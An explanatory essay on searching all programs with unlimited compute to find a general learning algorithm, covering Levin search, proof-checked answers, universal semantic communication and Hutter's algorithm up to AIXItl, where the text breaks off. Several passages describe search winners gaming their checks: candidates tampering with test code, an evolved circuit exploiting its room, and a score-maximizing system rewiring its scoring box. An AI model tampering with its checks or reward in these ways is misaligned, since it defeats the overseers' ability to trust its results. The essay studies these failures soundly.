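# Using unlimited compute to search for a general learning algorithm, and verifying the result without knowing how it works

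## Searching for a learning algorithm without understanding the candidates

A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns data or experience into a predictor or a way of acting. People designed most of the ones in use and could explain at least roughly why they ought to work. In program search, a computer instead generates many programs, tries each of them on some tests, and keeps whatever does well. Nobody needs to have thought of the winning program beforehand or to understand it afterwards.

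On real computers, a search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible programs, so most of the effort goes into deciding where to look. With unlimited computing power, the search could cover every program up to a given length. Those programs would presumably include a general learner, one that can learn a wide range of things nobody prepared it for. The hard part would be designing tests that could identify it from its behaviour alone.

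### Enumerate, test, keep the shortest and fastest

In November 2020 Yitz, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, put the free-computing question in the form of a short story, *What could one do with truly unlimited computational power*. A laptop arrives in a cardboard box. Its owner can type in any program and any finite number of computations per second, however large, and reads the output one minute later. One of the replies proposed using the machine for program search, roughly as follows:

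1. Write a set of test cases, each one an input together with the output it should produce.
2. Generate every program up to some length, say 100 megabytes.
3. Run every program on all the test cases and throw away those that fail.
4. Return the shortest, fastest program that is left.

A *candidate* is a program that the search considers, and the *checker* is whatever accepts or rejects it (here, the test cases). Another reply estimated how long nearly the same procedure would take. If every candidate of fewer than X bits runs for time Y, the search takes time on the order of Y·2^X, so each extra bit of length doubles the search time. With a limit of 100 megabytes, X is 800 million, and the number of candidates has about 240 million digits.

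If the last step doesn't require the shortest program, the search can return a table that only lists every test input beside its right answer. The table passes every test but is useless on any new input. Preferring short programs rules it out only if the tests contain enough material. A table grows with the number of test cases, while a program that computes the answers by a rule stays the same size, so with enough cases the rule-based program is shorter. If a general learner takes ten megabytes to write down and the answers to all the tests fit into one, the shortest passing program is still a table or something close to it. The reply that gives a price has no protection against this, because it keeps the candidate whose outputs come closest to the wanted ones, and any table that fits within X bits ties for first place.

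The "fastest" criterion guards against very short programs that do well only because the machine running them is imaginary. A few lines of code can amount to "try every possible plan and take the best one", pass every test, and then fail to finish a single step on a real computer within billions of years. According to *Unbounded analysis*, an essay on programs too large to run, a simple Python program should behave superintelligently given enough computing power, under some idealised assumptions about how it is connected to the world. A search that selected only for short length could easily return a program like that. Run times on the imaginary laptop don't show how long a program would take on a real one, so the search also needs an accurate emulator of an ordinary computer on which to time each candidate.

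The two conditions are in tension, and the reply leaves open how many extra bits of length a given gain in speed is worth. One could set a time limit that a real computer can meet and choose the shortest candidate that runs within it, but many other tradeoffs are possible.

Running the candidates is also risky because, in a language such as Python or C, some can alter the testing code and change the verdict. An exhaustive search finds all of these, along with every exploitable bug in the language's implementation. The reply therefore recommends using a language that doesn't let programs tamper with the tests, and cross-checking the output. It also raises the moral concern that 100 megabytes might be enough to encode a mind that suffers, which the search would run.

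### A learner, or something that has already learned

The procedure finds a program that gets the test cases right, but whether that program is a learning algorithm depends on what the test cases are. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) write down the distinction between a learning algorithm and a trained model for language models. The learning algorithm is a training routine $\mathcal{A}$, which takes data $D$ and settings $H$ and produces a trained model $M$. The model's loss $\mathcal{L}(M)$ is its error in predicting held-out text, meaning text that wasn't used in training. Running $\mathcal{A}$ on French text produces a model that predicts French, and running it on Japanese text produces a different model that predicts Japanese.

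A 100-megabyte candidate can hold a great deal of ready-made knowledge, so a search that tests candidates only with questions about French may well return an $M$. To find an $\mathcal{A}$, the search has to give each candidate material to learn from in every test and then ask about that material. The tests also have to differ enough that storing all the answers would take more bits than storing a way to learn them. Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate the difference with chess in *Universal Intelligence*. If someone had changed the rules, Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would have been useless until people reworked it.

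Some tests require the candidate to act as well as predict. An *environment* is a process that takes an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history of actions and observations. Legg and Hutter's example is a game with two coins. Each round, the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The coins and the payout are the environment. One policy is to always guess one, and another is to keep count and change the guess if the coins look biased. On fair coins, the first policy wins half the rounds, the best possible rate, and the second wins about as often.

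A tester who uses only fair coins cannot tell these two policies apart, so the tester has to think of trying biased ones. If the coins land heads nine times in ten, exactly one head comes up in 18 per cent of rounds and two heads in 81 per cent, and the policy that counts soon does much better than the one that doesn't. This is a *black-box test*, in which the tester may run a candidate on chosen inputs but may not inspect its program or internal states. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes a much larger test of the same type, which requires only that an agent can produce output and receive input that includes a reward.

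With a *specification*, a precise statement of what a correct program must do, the search would no longer depend on somebody having the right idea. For sorting, a specification could be "return the same numbers in ascending order". Test cases define the correct output only for the inputs somebody wrote down.

### Short in which language?

The *description length* of an object, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. In Legg and Hutter's notation, for a string $x$,

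$$K(x) := \min_p \{\, l(p) : \mathcal{U}(p) = x \,\}$$

where $l(p)$ is the length of the program $p$. A string of a trillion zeros has a tiny description length, because a one-line loop prints it. A record of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

The symbol $\mathcal{U}$ stands for the *reference machine*, the universal computer or programming language, such as Python or assembler, used to measure description lengths. Switching reference machines changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. This result is called the invariance theorem. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) objects that the choice of machine is still arbitrary, though theorists sometimes take the theorem to mean that it is irrelevant. The choice of language is part of the checker, and it can matter a good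 deal for the naive search. For example, if a language had a one-letter command that printed the answers to the test set, the stored table would be the shortest program of all.

Candidates that pass the same tests can still give different answers on the next one, and length is one way to choose between them. Legg and Hutter use the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 as an example. The obvious rule, $2k$, gives 10 as the next number, but the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Solomonoff's *universal prior* weights such hypotheses by length, halving the weight for every extra bit. If the polynomial takes 40 more bits to write down than $2k$, it starts with about a trillionth of the simple rule's weight.

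Solomonoff's method differs from the naive search in one respect that is easy to miss, which is that it never picks a winner. It keeps every hypothesis that fits and averages their predictions, in the manner that *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) sets out for Bayesian prediction generally:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(x)$$

Each $\nu$ is a hypothesis about where the data come from, $\nu(x)$ is the probability it gives to the data $x$, and $w_\nu$ is the weight it had before any data arrived. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that if the data come from any computable process $\mu$, the universal mixture's prediction error has a bound that depends on $K(\mu)$. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) states the result compactly. This result is the best theoretical reason for preferring short programs, but it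 applies to the whole weighted mixture and does not automatically hold for the shortest program that fits the data.

### Very large computers and impossible ones

Neither $K(x)$ nor the universal prior is computable. To be certain that a program is the shortest one that prints $x$, we would have to know that no shorter program that is still running will eventually print $x$ and stop. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is known as the halting problem. No formula gives a safe time limit either, because the longest that a halting program of a given size can run grows faster than any computable function of the size, as an article in the magazine Strange Horizons explains.

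Arbital's *Hypercomputer*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines a *hypercomputer* as an imaginary device that can answer questions no finite computer can answer, even in the limit of arbitrarily large ones. Solomonoff's method and AIXI both require one. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's ideal reward-seeking agent, which builds on Solomonoff's method.

Yitz's laptop is a finite computer, though one too big for this universe, because any speed its owner types in is a finite number. Arbital's *Unphysically large finite computer* guesses that a clever civilisation might get about a googol ($10^{100}$) computations out of the universe. That would not be enough to run every 42-byte program for a single step, since there are more than a googol of them. The naive search is therefore far beyond what physics allows, but the time limit Y keeps it finite. The limit does reject some candidates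 that would have passed eventually, but if Y is generous, the demand for speed would have rejected them anyway, so the halting problem has very little effect on this particular procedure.

### What free computing supplies and what it leaves out

With unlimited compute, a search could run every candidate on every input that anyone can write down, and simulate any world that anyone can specify exactly. For example, the rules of Go are short and complete, so a search could generate all Go-playing programs and have them play each other until one clearly won, without using records of human games.

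Unlimited compute does not supply the specification. When a commenter suggested that a fast enough machine would yield superhuman AI within a day, Yitz asked what the program's "win condition" would be. The answer was the recipe that takes Y·2^X computation to imitate given inputs and outputs, and the commenter conceded that it covers modelling problems but, as it stands, not learning to act. *Unbounded analysis* describes how long a gap like this can go unnoticed. A programmer sets out to write a perfect chess player, builds the board display and the move input, leaves the module that evaluates moves until last, and then has nothing to write in it. Someone searching for a program that "behaves like a general learner" could likewise find that they cannot write the test for it.

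Data from the real world are missing too. Yitz pointed out that simulating a human cell requires knowing what the cell contains, which takes fieldwork to find out. Kim and colleagues tested a small version of the problem by allowing themselves unlimited computing but only 200 million tokens (word fragments) of web text. With standard methods, more passes over the text or a larger model eventually worsened the results, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With much stronger regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting accidents of its training text, loss fell steadily as models grew, but towards a limit, estimated from a fitted curve at 3.43 for an infinitely large model. Averaging ever more separately trained models lowered the limit to 3.34, and retuning the models for averaging lowered it to 3.27. The group estimates that the best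 combination of methods did as well as the standard recipe would with 5.17 times the data.

So a better algorithm can replace a good deal of data, while adding compute to the same algorithm eventually stops helping. These floors are extrapolations. The first is based on four model sizes, and the other two are based on ensembles of increasing size whose members all had 300 million parameters. Each floor applies to one training recipe. A search over all programs might find a recipe with a lower floor, but it could not recover facts that the text gives no evidence about.

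Language-model developers are already short of training text. Kim and colleagues cite figures showing that the computing used for training grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows 3 per cent a year. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as fresh text, but the gains from further repetition shrank rapidly. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that having too little distinct text hurts larger models more.

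### Turing's child machine

The proposal to find a learner by trial and selection goes back to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing wanted a machine that could pass for a human in written conversation, and estimated that sixty programmers working at his own pace might write one by hand in fifty years. It seemed easier to him to program something like a child's mind, which he hoped would hold "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educate it. In present terms, the child's mind is the learning algorithm, and educating it produces the trained model.

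Turing thought nobody could expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another and compare. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the "judgment of the experimenter" in place of natural selection.

Turing also expected the teacher of such a machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Yet he expected the experimenter to outpace evolution by tracing the cause of a weakness and thinking of a change that would fix it, which takes some understanding of the machine. The exhaustive version of the search does without this diagnosis and uses more computation instead.

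The paper also describes a small program that Turing had put on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Unlimited compute would make the challenge much easier, because one could list every program that fits in that storage and eliminate those that disagree with the replies. But the remaining programs would still include any that match all the replies so far and differ from Turing's on an untried number.

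### Why assume unlimited computing at all?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned the assumption of unlimited compute into a research method, which it defended in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). Its researchers look for problems they could not solve even if the challenge were far simpler, for instance if they had vast computing power and a very simple goal. Chess illustrates the method. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching the whole tree of legal moves, which no real computer could do. Shannon, unlike Poe, understood what the work involved, 47 years before Deep Blue's victory.

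MIRI's test case is a computer the size of Jupiter with the task of making as much diamond as possible. If the task were instead to answer questions posed and scored by an indestructible box, brute force would succeed. The computer could treat every program up to some complexity as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that disagree with what the box has done, and choose the actions that the rest predict will score highly. It would never need to look inside a hypothesis, because the box supplies the score. If the box is breakable, the plan with the best score is very likely one that opens the box and rewires it. Making diamond has no box to supply a score, so the computer would have to find the carbon atoms within its own model of the world, and nothing in an opaque program labels which parts represent them.

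A commenter on the post suggested that vast computing power might make the problem harder, and MIRI replied that one can always leave spare computing unused. The response to MIRI was that assuming unlimited computing could still direct attention to the wrong places, since real systems have to use computing sparingly. This objection has some force for program search, because only the speed requirement restricts the winner to programs that could run on computers anyone could build.

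MIRI also cites a real search. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the winning designs did not use the capacitors that human engineers rely on. Instead, it used the tracks of the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The circuit passed its test, but it would have failed in a room without that computer.

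Any search of this kind, real or imaginary, can be described by what is searched, how the winner is selected, and what passing the test establishes. Bird and Layzell searched circuits on one physical board and selected the winner by measuring whether the output oscillated. Passing established only that this board oscillated in that room.

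## Levin search and answers that can be checked

The exhaustive search described so far needs a maximum program length and a maximum running time for each program, both chosen in advance. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a universal search that needs neither limit. It works on problems whose answers can be checked quickly, even if they are hard to find.

Factoring is a problem of this type. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is right. In general, the task is to find a $y$ with $g(y) = x$, given $x$ and a function $g$ that a computer can evaluate quickly.

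### Running every program at once

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes Levin's procedure, which comes down to four steps:

1. Start every program $p$ on the input $x$, all in parallel.
2. Give each program a fraction $2^{-l(p)}$ of the computing time, where $l(p)$ is its length in bits.
3. Whenever a program outputs some $y$, compute $g(y)$ and compare it with $x$.
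4. Stop at the first $y$ that passes, and return it.

Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. By the Kraft inequality, the shares add up to no more than the total time as long as no program is the beginning of a longer one.

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives a version that runs programs in turn, since no real machine can start infinitely many. The first round has a budget of $t = 2$ steps, and each later round doubles the budget. In a round with budget $t$, every program $p$ whose length $l(p)$ is at most $\log_2 t$ bits runs from the beginning for at most $t \cdot 2^{-l(p)}$ steps. Longer programs first run in later rounds, and a program that loops forever uses only its own share of each round's budget.

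The bound on the search time follows directly from the shares. Suppose some program $p$ solves the problem, and write $time_p^+(x)$ for the time it takes to produce its answer plus the time to check it. Since $p$ gets a fraction $2^{-l(p)}$ of the computing, it finishes by the time the whole search has used

$$2^{l(p)} \cdot time_p^+(x).$$

The search ends sooner if another program succeeds before $p$. In the version with rounds, each round takes no more time than its budget, so all the rounds up to a budget of $T$ take less than $2 + 4 + \dots + T < 2T$. If $p$ uses its full allowance in the last round, then $T = 2^{l(p)} \cdot time_p^+(x)$, and the total time is less than twice the parallel bound. In the worst case, $p$ almost finishes one round earlier, and the total is almost four times the bound.

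Suppose a program takes one second to find and check the answer. If the program is 20 bits long, the search takes at most $2^{20}$ seconds, or about 12 days. If it is 100 bits long, which is about a dozen characters of text, the limit is $2^{100}$ seconds. That is about $4 \times 10^{22}$ years, or roughly three trillion times the age of the universe.

The factor $2^{l(p)}$ is enormous, but it doesn't depend on $x$. If an undiscovered fast factoring method exists, Levin search already factors large numbers in time proportional to that method's running time. Chedid notes that if P = NP, meaning every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, Levin search would provide a quick method for solving such problems without anyone having to invent one.

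Levin search also determines how many extra bits of length a gain in speed is worth, which the naive search left open. It reaches programs in order of $l(p) + \log_2 t$, where $l(p)$ is the program's length in bits and $t$ is its running time, so one bit is worth one doubling of speed. It reaches a program that is ten bits longer than another first if the longer one is more than 1,024 times faster. A string's Levin complexity is the smallest value of this sum over all programs that print the string. Unlike description length, it is computable, because the time term limits how long each short program has to be run.

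### Trust in the checker alone

Step 3 is necessary because, as Hutter puts it, "the output of any program can be anything". Nearly all the programs in the search are useless, and the search accepts none of them until an output passes the check. Anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying 83 by 97, whether the winning program used a sieve, made a lucky guess, or printed digits it already contained.

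Levin search poses one problem at a time, so a program that merely stores the answer is as good as one that computes it, whereas in the naive search such a program was a failure. Programs that store the answer also limit the search time. A program that prints $y$ outright is only slightly longer than $y$, so the search never takes much more than $2^{l(y)}$ times as long as printing and checking $y$.

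For the same reason, the user learns very little about a program that succeeds. It has produced one checked answer to one problem and may fail on the next $x$, in which case the search has to start again. Hutter explains that Levin search cannot directly find a program that computes a given function on every input, because that would require deciding whether each candidate computes that function.

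Some problems don't fit the method. If no $y$ exists, the search runs forever, so it can find a solution to a set of constraints but cannot report that no solution exists. Hutter also lists reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act from rewards, among the problems that cannot be put into the form the search requires.

### A proof that nobody had understood

A mathematical proof becomes a checkable answer once somebody writes it in a formal language. Lean is a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013. Each step of a Lean proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a fairly small program called the kernel checks that it does. In Levin's terms, $y$ is the proof and running the kernel is the check.

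On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat the Machines* (2026) describes the conjecture roughly as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable.

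The proof came with a Lean certificate. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that it appeared almost none of the released proofs had yet been understood by any human. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for many years, found the paper nearly impossible to read without AI help. She described a recursive construction built on a bizarre new code, and said the citations were often irrelevant. Lean's kernel checks the proof's steps however hard the paper is to read, so people who trust the kernel could accept the proof before anyone knew why it works or how the system found it.

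Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to read the statement and its definitions to make sure they express the conjecture. The statement and definitions are the specification, and checking them is much less work than following the proof.

The Lean check of the Unique Games Conjecture proof covers only that theorem, so readers cannot extend their trust in it to the model's other work in the same release. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, relays OpenAI's notice that an unreleased internal model produced the manuscripts, that not all of them have Lean versions, and that some of the others "could have issues". Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that of 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three and patched 14 the day after the release because of a sign error.

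One remedy is to check every answer separately. Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* describes a DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, that settled nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It wrote all the proofs in Lean, so a computer can check each one separately.

### A helper whose language is unknown

Levin search assumes that the user can read what the programs print. But a program found by enumeration comes without documentation, and it might be an excellent problem solver that takes questions only in some unknown code. Juba and Sudan studied a problem of this kind in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (2007), a draft of work that appeared as *Universal Semantic Communication I* (2008).

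Their two players are Bob, an ordinary computer with limited time, and Alice, who can solve much harder problems. Bob wants yes-or-no answers to questions of some hard type, but the two have no common language. Alice counts as helpful if some efficient program could get the right answers from her, whatever messages she has exchanged before. The condition about earlier messages excludes an Alice who secretly flips a coin each round and reverses her answer when it lands heads. Bob has no way to get the right answers from such an Alice, even though she knows them.

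Bob's method is close to Levin's. He tries every possible interpreter, meaning a program for talking to Alice, and gives each one a limited time. With each interpreter, he tries to get Alice to convince him of an answer through an *interactive proof*, in which a questioner with little computing power uses random questions to test a much stronger prover. A false claim is very unlikely to pass. If the interpreter is wrong, it produces gibberish, the proof fails, and Bob moves on to the next one. Bob also runs a slow method of solving the problem himself, so he eventually finishes even if Alice doesn't help.

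Juba and Sudan proved that this works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They also proved that for any problem outside PSPACE and any strategy Bob might use, there is an Alice who would help somebody else but with whom Bob fails. If Bob understood and trusted an all-powerful Alice, he could use her answers to questions far beyond PSPACE. Without a common language, he can benefit only from the kind of answers he could check if he understood her but didn't trust her.

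The search again takes exponential time. Suppose Alice ignores every message that doesn't begin with a $k$-bit password. Bob can only try the $2^k$ possible passwords. Juba and Sudan used such Alices to show that no strategy avoids exponential time in general, unless Bob could have solved the problems efficiently without her.

Bob can succeed without learning Alice's language. Juba and Sudan imagine two speakers who use "left" and "right" with opposite meanings, and likewise "clockwise" and "counter-clockwise". Their conversation makes sense to both, and neither will notice the difference if nothing they do depends on it.

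### What feedback the user needs

Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, extended the result from solving problems to goals of any kind. In their model, a user wants to achieve a goal in the world with the help of a server, such as a printer whose file format the user doesn't know. An imaginary referee watches the world and decides whether the user has succeeded.

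The user cannot see the referee's verdict and needs a substitute, which Goldreich and colleagues call *sensing*. It is a yes-or-no signal that the user can compute from what it has seen so far, and it must meet two conditions:

- It is *safe* if the user eventually gets a negative signal whenever the goal is not being achieved.
- It is *viable* if, with a suitable strategy and server, the negative signals eventually stop.

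Neither safety nor viability is enough alone, since a signal that always reads "no" is safe and one that always reads "yes" is viable, but both are useless. If sensing meets both conditions, the user can try every strategy in turn and drop each one when the signal turns negative. The user then achieves the goal with any server in the class, provided that for each server some strategy would have achieved it with positive signals. With a printer, for example, the user tries every format and looks at the paper.

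Whether the user needs sensing depends on the goal. Goldreich and colleagues showed that sensing is necessary for one-shot goals, where the user acts, stops and has either succeeded or failed. A user who reliably stops only after succeeding must already have a way to recognise success, because the stopping rule provides that signal.

Some goals that repeat forever are easier to achieve because they allow wrong attempts. In one example, the world gives the user a message in each session, and the session succeeds if the server delivers the right response at any point, whatever else it delivers. The user can try the first strategy on a list in the first session, the first two in the second, and so on. If the seventeenth strategy works, every session from the seventeenth onwards succeeds, although the user never finds out which strategy worked. This method fails if wrong attempts count against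 the user. In another example, the world picks a whole number and the user gets one guess per session. If the world reports whether each guess was right, the user eventually finds the number and can repeat it forever, but without the reports the user can't know when to stop changing its guess.

Picking one program from a search and then relying on it is much more like a one-shot goal than a forgiving one. The person choosing needs a test that rejects programs that aren't general learners, and enumerating more programs does not provide one.

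### How far learning can shorten the search

Levin search starts from scratch on every problem. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff proposed keeping a library of solutions to earlier problems and letting new programs refer to them, an idea that Chedid thinks deserves more attention. If a 100-bit program consists of parts already in the library, and 20 bits are enough to name them, the factor in the bound falls from $2^{100}$ to $2^{20}$, and the search that took $4 \times 10^{22}$ years takes 12 days.

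Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, ask how large this saving can be when a checker is available. Their answer is

$$\log \text{speed-up} = I(h : D),$$

where $h$ is the solution, $D$ is the data from past experience, and $I(h:D)$ is the information they share, meaning roughly the number of bits by which having $D$ shortens the description of $h$. In the library example these are the 80 bits saved, which make the search $2^{80}$ times faster.

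There is also a limit on what any amount of data can do. The logarithm of the speed-up cannot exceed $K(q)$, the description length of the process that generated the data. If a 30-bit program generates everything in some artificial world, past data from that world can make a solver at most about a billion times faster. Simple worlds are easy to explain, but on this account they leave a solver little to learn that would save it time. Achille and Soatto assume that human-generated data behave differently, with the information shared by two stretches of $n$ tokens growing in proportion to $n^\beta$ for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1. For a solution of length $T_h$, they derive

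$$\log \text{speed-up}(n) = T_h^{\beta} - \beta\,\frac{T_h}{n^{1-\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ and a solution of 10,000 tokens, the formula gives 50 after training on 10,000 tokens and 95 after a million, and it never passes 100.

The result most relevant to unlimited compute is negative. With unlimited time, a solver can answer every checkable question by brute force without learning anything, just as one could prove theorems by listing all possible proofs until one passes. Achille and Soatto call such systems "savants" and warn that models may drift in this direction as they grow. A search that rewards only correct answers therefore gives a learner no advantage over a program that tries everything. The naive search's time penalty has a second purpose, which is to make information from the past useful.

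But a time penalty doesn't guarantee that the search finds a learner either. Achille and Soatto assume that the useful information comes from training data. In a search over all programs, a candidate can have the same information built in from the start, and a fast correct answer doesn't show whether the program learned that information or started with it. Their theory also doesn't cover tasks where the solver has to learn what counts as success.

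### From a checked answer to a general learner

Juba and Sudan suggest a test of intelligence based on answers that Bob can check. Bob sends Alice a function $f$ that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and asks her to choose a random $x$, send him $f(x)$, and then send $x$. If applying $f$ to her $x$ gives the value she sent first, and he couldn't have found $x$ himself, Bob can conclude that she understood at least the instruction to compute $f$. This conclusion is sound but modest, because an ordinary program interpreter with a random-number generator could pass the test without learning anything from experience.

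Levin search could find a general learner directly only if somebody supplied a quick check that accepts general learners and rejects everything else. Such a check is difficult to write because whether a program is a general learner depends on how it would behave across a huge range of tasks, most of which nobody will ever pose. No single output can prove this the way the pair 83 and 97 proves that 8051 has two factors.

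A tester can check a candidate's answers to a thousand learning tasks with complete certainty and still not know how it will do on the next one. A failure can be more informative, because failing a single task that any general learner should manage is enough to reject the candidate. A checker could instead verify a single proof covering all the program's inputs, but someone would first have to define "general learner" formally.

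## Hutter's algorithm, AIXItl and selection by proof

In 2002 Hutter published a search that checks whole programs, rather than single outputs as Levin search does. It accepts a program only after finding a proof that the program gives the right output on every possible input. A computer checks the proof, as in Lean, so nobody has to understand the program.

The user first has to specify the function to compute. An easy way to do this is to supply a program $p^*$ that is obviously correct, even if very slow. For sorting, $p^*$ could try every ordering of a list until it finds one in ascending order. The algorithm then looks for faster programs that provably compute the same function.

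### Proving, timing and running

Three processes run at the same time:

- Process A gets 10 per cent of the computing time. It goes through all proofs in some formal system of axioms and rules, looking for proofs that a program $p$ gives the same output as $p^*$ on every input and never takes longer than $t_p(x)$ on input $x$. It puts each such program on a list, together with its time bound.
- Process B also gets 10 per cent. It calculates the listed time bounds for the input at hand and keeps track of the lowest one.
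- Process C gets 80 per cent. It runs the program with the lowest bound for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, each time starting afresh with whichever program is best by then. When a program finishes, C prints its output and everything stops.

Hutter proved that the total time is at most

$$5 \cdot t_p(x) + d_p \cdot time_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

for every program $p$ that process A would eventually put on the list.

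The first term is the time spent running $p$. Suppose $p$ needs 1,025 steps. C's run of 1,024 steps stops one step too early, and by the end of the next run C has used up to 4,095 steps, about four times as many as $p$ needs. C gets only four fifths of the computing time, so the total time is up to about five times what $p$ needs.

In the second term, $time_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate the bound. This is usually tiny, since a bound such as $2n^3$ takes only a few multiplications. The constant $d_p = 40 \cdot 2^{l(p)+l(t_p)}$ is large because process B divides its time as Levin search does, giving less time to longer programs and bounds.

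The last term, $c_p$, is the cost of finding the proof. If the proof is $\ell$ bits long, process A may have to go through almost $2^{\ell+1}$ others, and checking each takes a number of steps proportional to $\ell^2$ at most. Hutter's estimate is

$$c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\ell+1} \cdot O(\ell^2).$$

If we take $O(\ell^2)$ to be $\ell^2$, a proof of 100 bits requires $10^{36}$ steps. A machine that does $10^{18}$ steps a second would need 32 billion years. At about 310 bits, the number of steps passes $10^{100}$, Arbital's guess for all the computing a civilisation could get out of the universe. For a proof that fills a page of 2,000 characters, $c_p$ has more than 4,800 digits.

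However large it is, $c_p$ doesn't depend on $x$. Process A does the same work for every input, so a machine that saves its progress does that work only once. On Yitz's imaginary laptop, the size of $c_p$ wouldn't matter.

Chedid proposes a variant that divides time among proofs by length, and derives a running time of $O(\ell^2) \cdot t_p(x)$ with no additive constant. But the derivation assumes that the search stops by time $t_p(x)$. The variant doesn't check a proof of $\ell$ bits until its time limit has reached $2^\ell$, so it still takes time exponential in $\ell$ on any input that $p$ handles quickly.

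Hutter's algorithm also changes the tradeoff between short and fast programs. If $p^*$ is the shortest program that provably computes the function, the algorithm built around it is only a fixed number of bits longer, and it is as fast as any provably correct program, apart from the factor of five and the constants. So one program can be nearly the shortest and, on large enough inputs, nearly the fastest, though $c_p$ is so large that those inputs would have to be very large.

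### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953, seems to be an obstacle to a search that tests programs for correctness. It covers any property that depends only on which function a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. No general procedure can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has such a property.

For example, no procedure can always tell whether a program sorts correctly. Given any program $Q$, we can write a second program that runs $Q$, ignores its output, and then sorts its own input correctly. The second program sorts if and only if $Q$ eventually stops, so a procedure that could always recognise sorting programs would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

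Process A doesn't conflict with the theorem, because it accepts programs that have proofs and gives no verdict on the rest. It therefore misses some correct programs. One example is a sorting program that, given a list of $n$ items, first searches all proofs of up to $n$ symbols for a contradiction in the formal system, and returns the list unsorted if it finds one. If the system is consistent, the program sorts every list. But a proof of this within the system would also prove the system's own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't contain such a proof.

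The loss in this example is small, because removing the pointless check leaves an ordinary sorting program that process A can find. Hutter's algorithm is itself a less artificial example. It always gives the right answer if its axioms are sound, but Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that nobody can prove this inside the system whose proofs the algorithm searches.

Hutter also avoids a difficulty by restricting the search to programs with proofs. Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of longer and faster ones.

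In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) argues that Rice's theorem matters less in practice than it seems to, because it concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, while a real machine meets only a limited number of events. With unlimited compute, we could check a sorting program on every list up to some size. To check a general learner this way, though, we would still have to specify the right response to each input.

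### From functions to agents

Hutter writes that "for poorly specified problems, Theorem 1 does not help at all". His theorem helps with computing the digits of $\pi$ or multiplying matrices, where a few lines define the right answer, but "behave intelligently in our world" is not specified in that way.

Hutter (2003) argues in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that driving a car or surviving in nature would remain hard even with unlimited computing, because these tasks are hard even to define properly. Hutter offers AIXI as the missing definition.

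AIXI applies Solomonoff's weighting to environments. Every program $q$ that fits the observations and rewards so far counts as a possible environment. The value of a policy $p$ is then

$$V_\xi^p = \sum_q 2^{-l(q)}\, V_q^p,$$

where $V_q^p$ is the total reward that $p$ would collect in environment $q$ from now on, and $\xi$ stands for the whole weighted mixture. AIXI always acts so as to make this value as high as possible. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) spells out the sense in which this is optimal: AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment, but no other agent has a higher expected reward under this weighting.

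AIXI can't be the specification for Hutter's 2002 algorithm. No program computes AIXI's actions, so process A would never add a program to its list. For agents, Hutter had to replace the requirement that a program be exactly correct with a weaker one.

### AIXItl

The result is AIXItl, a computable agent named after two limits that the user chooses, a maximum program length $l$ and a maximum time $t$ per step. The user also chooses a maximum proof length $L$. Each candidate policy has to output two things at every step, an action and a number $w$, which is a claim about the reward it can expect from then on. AIXItl works as follows:

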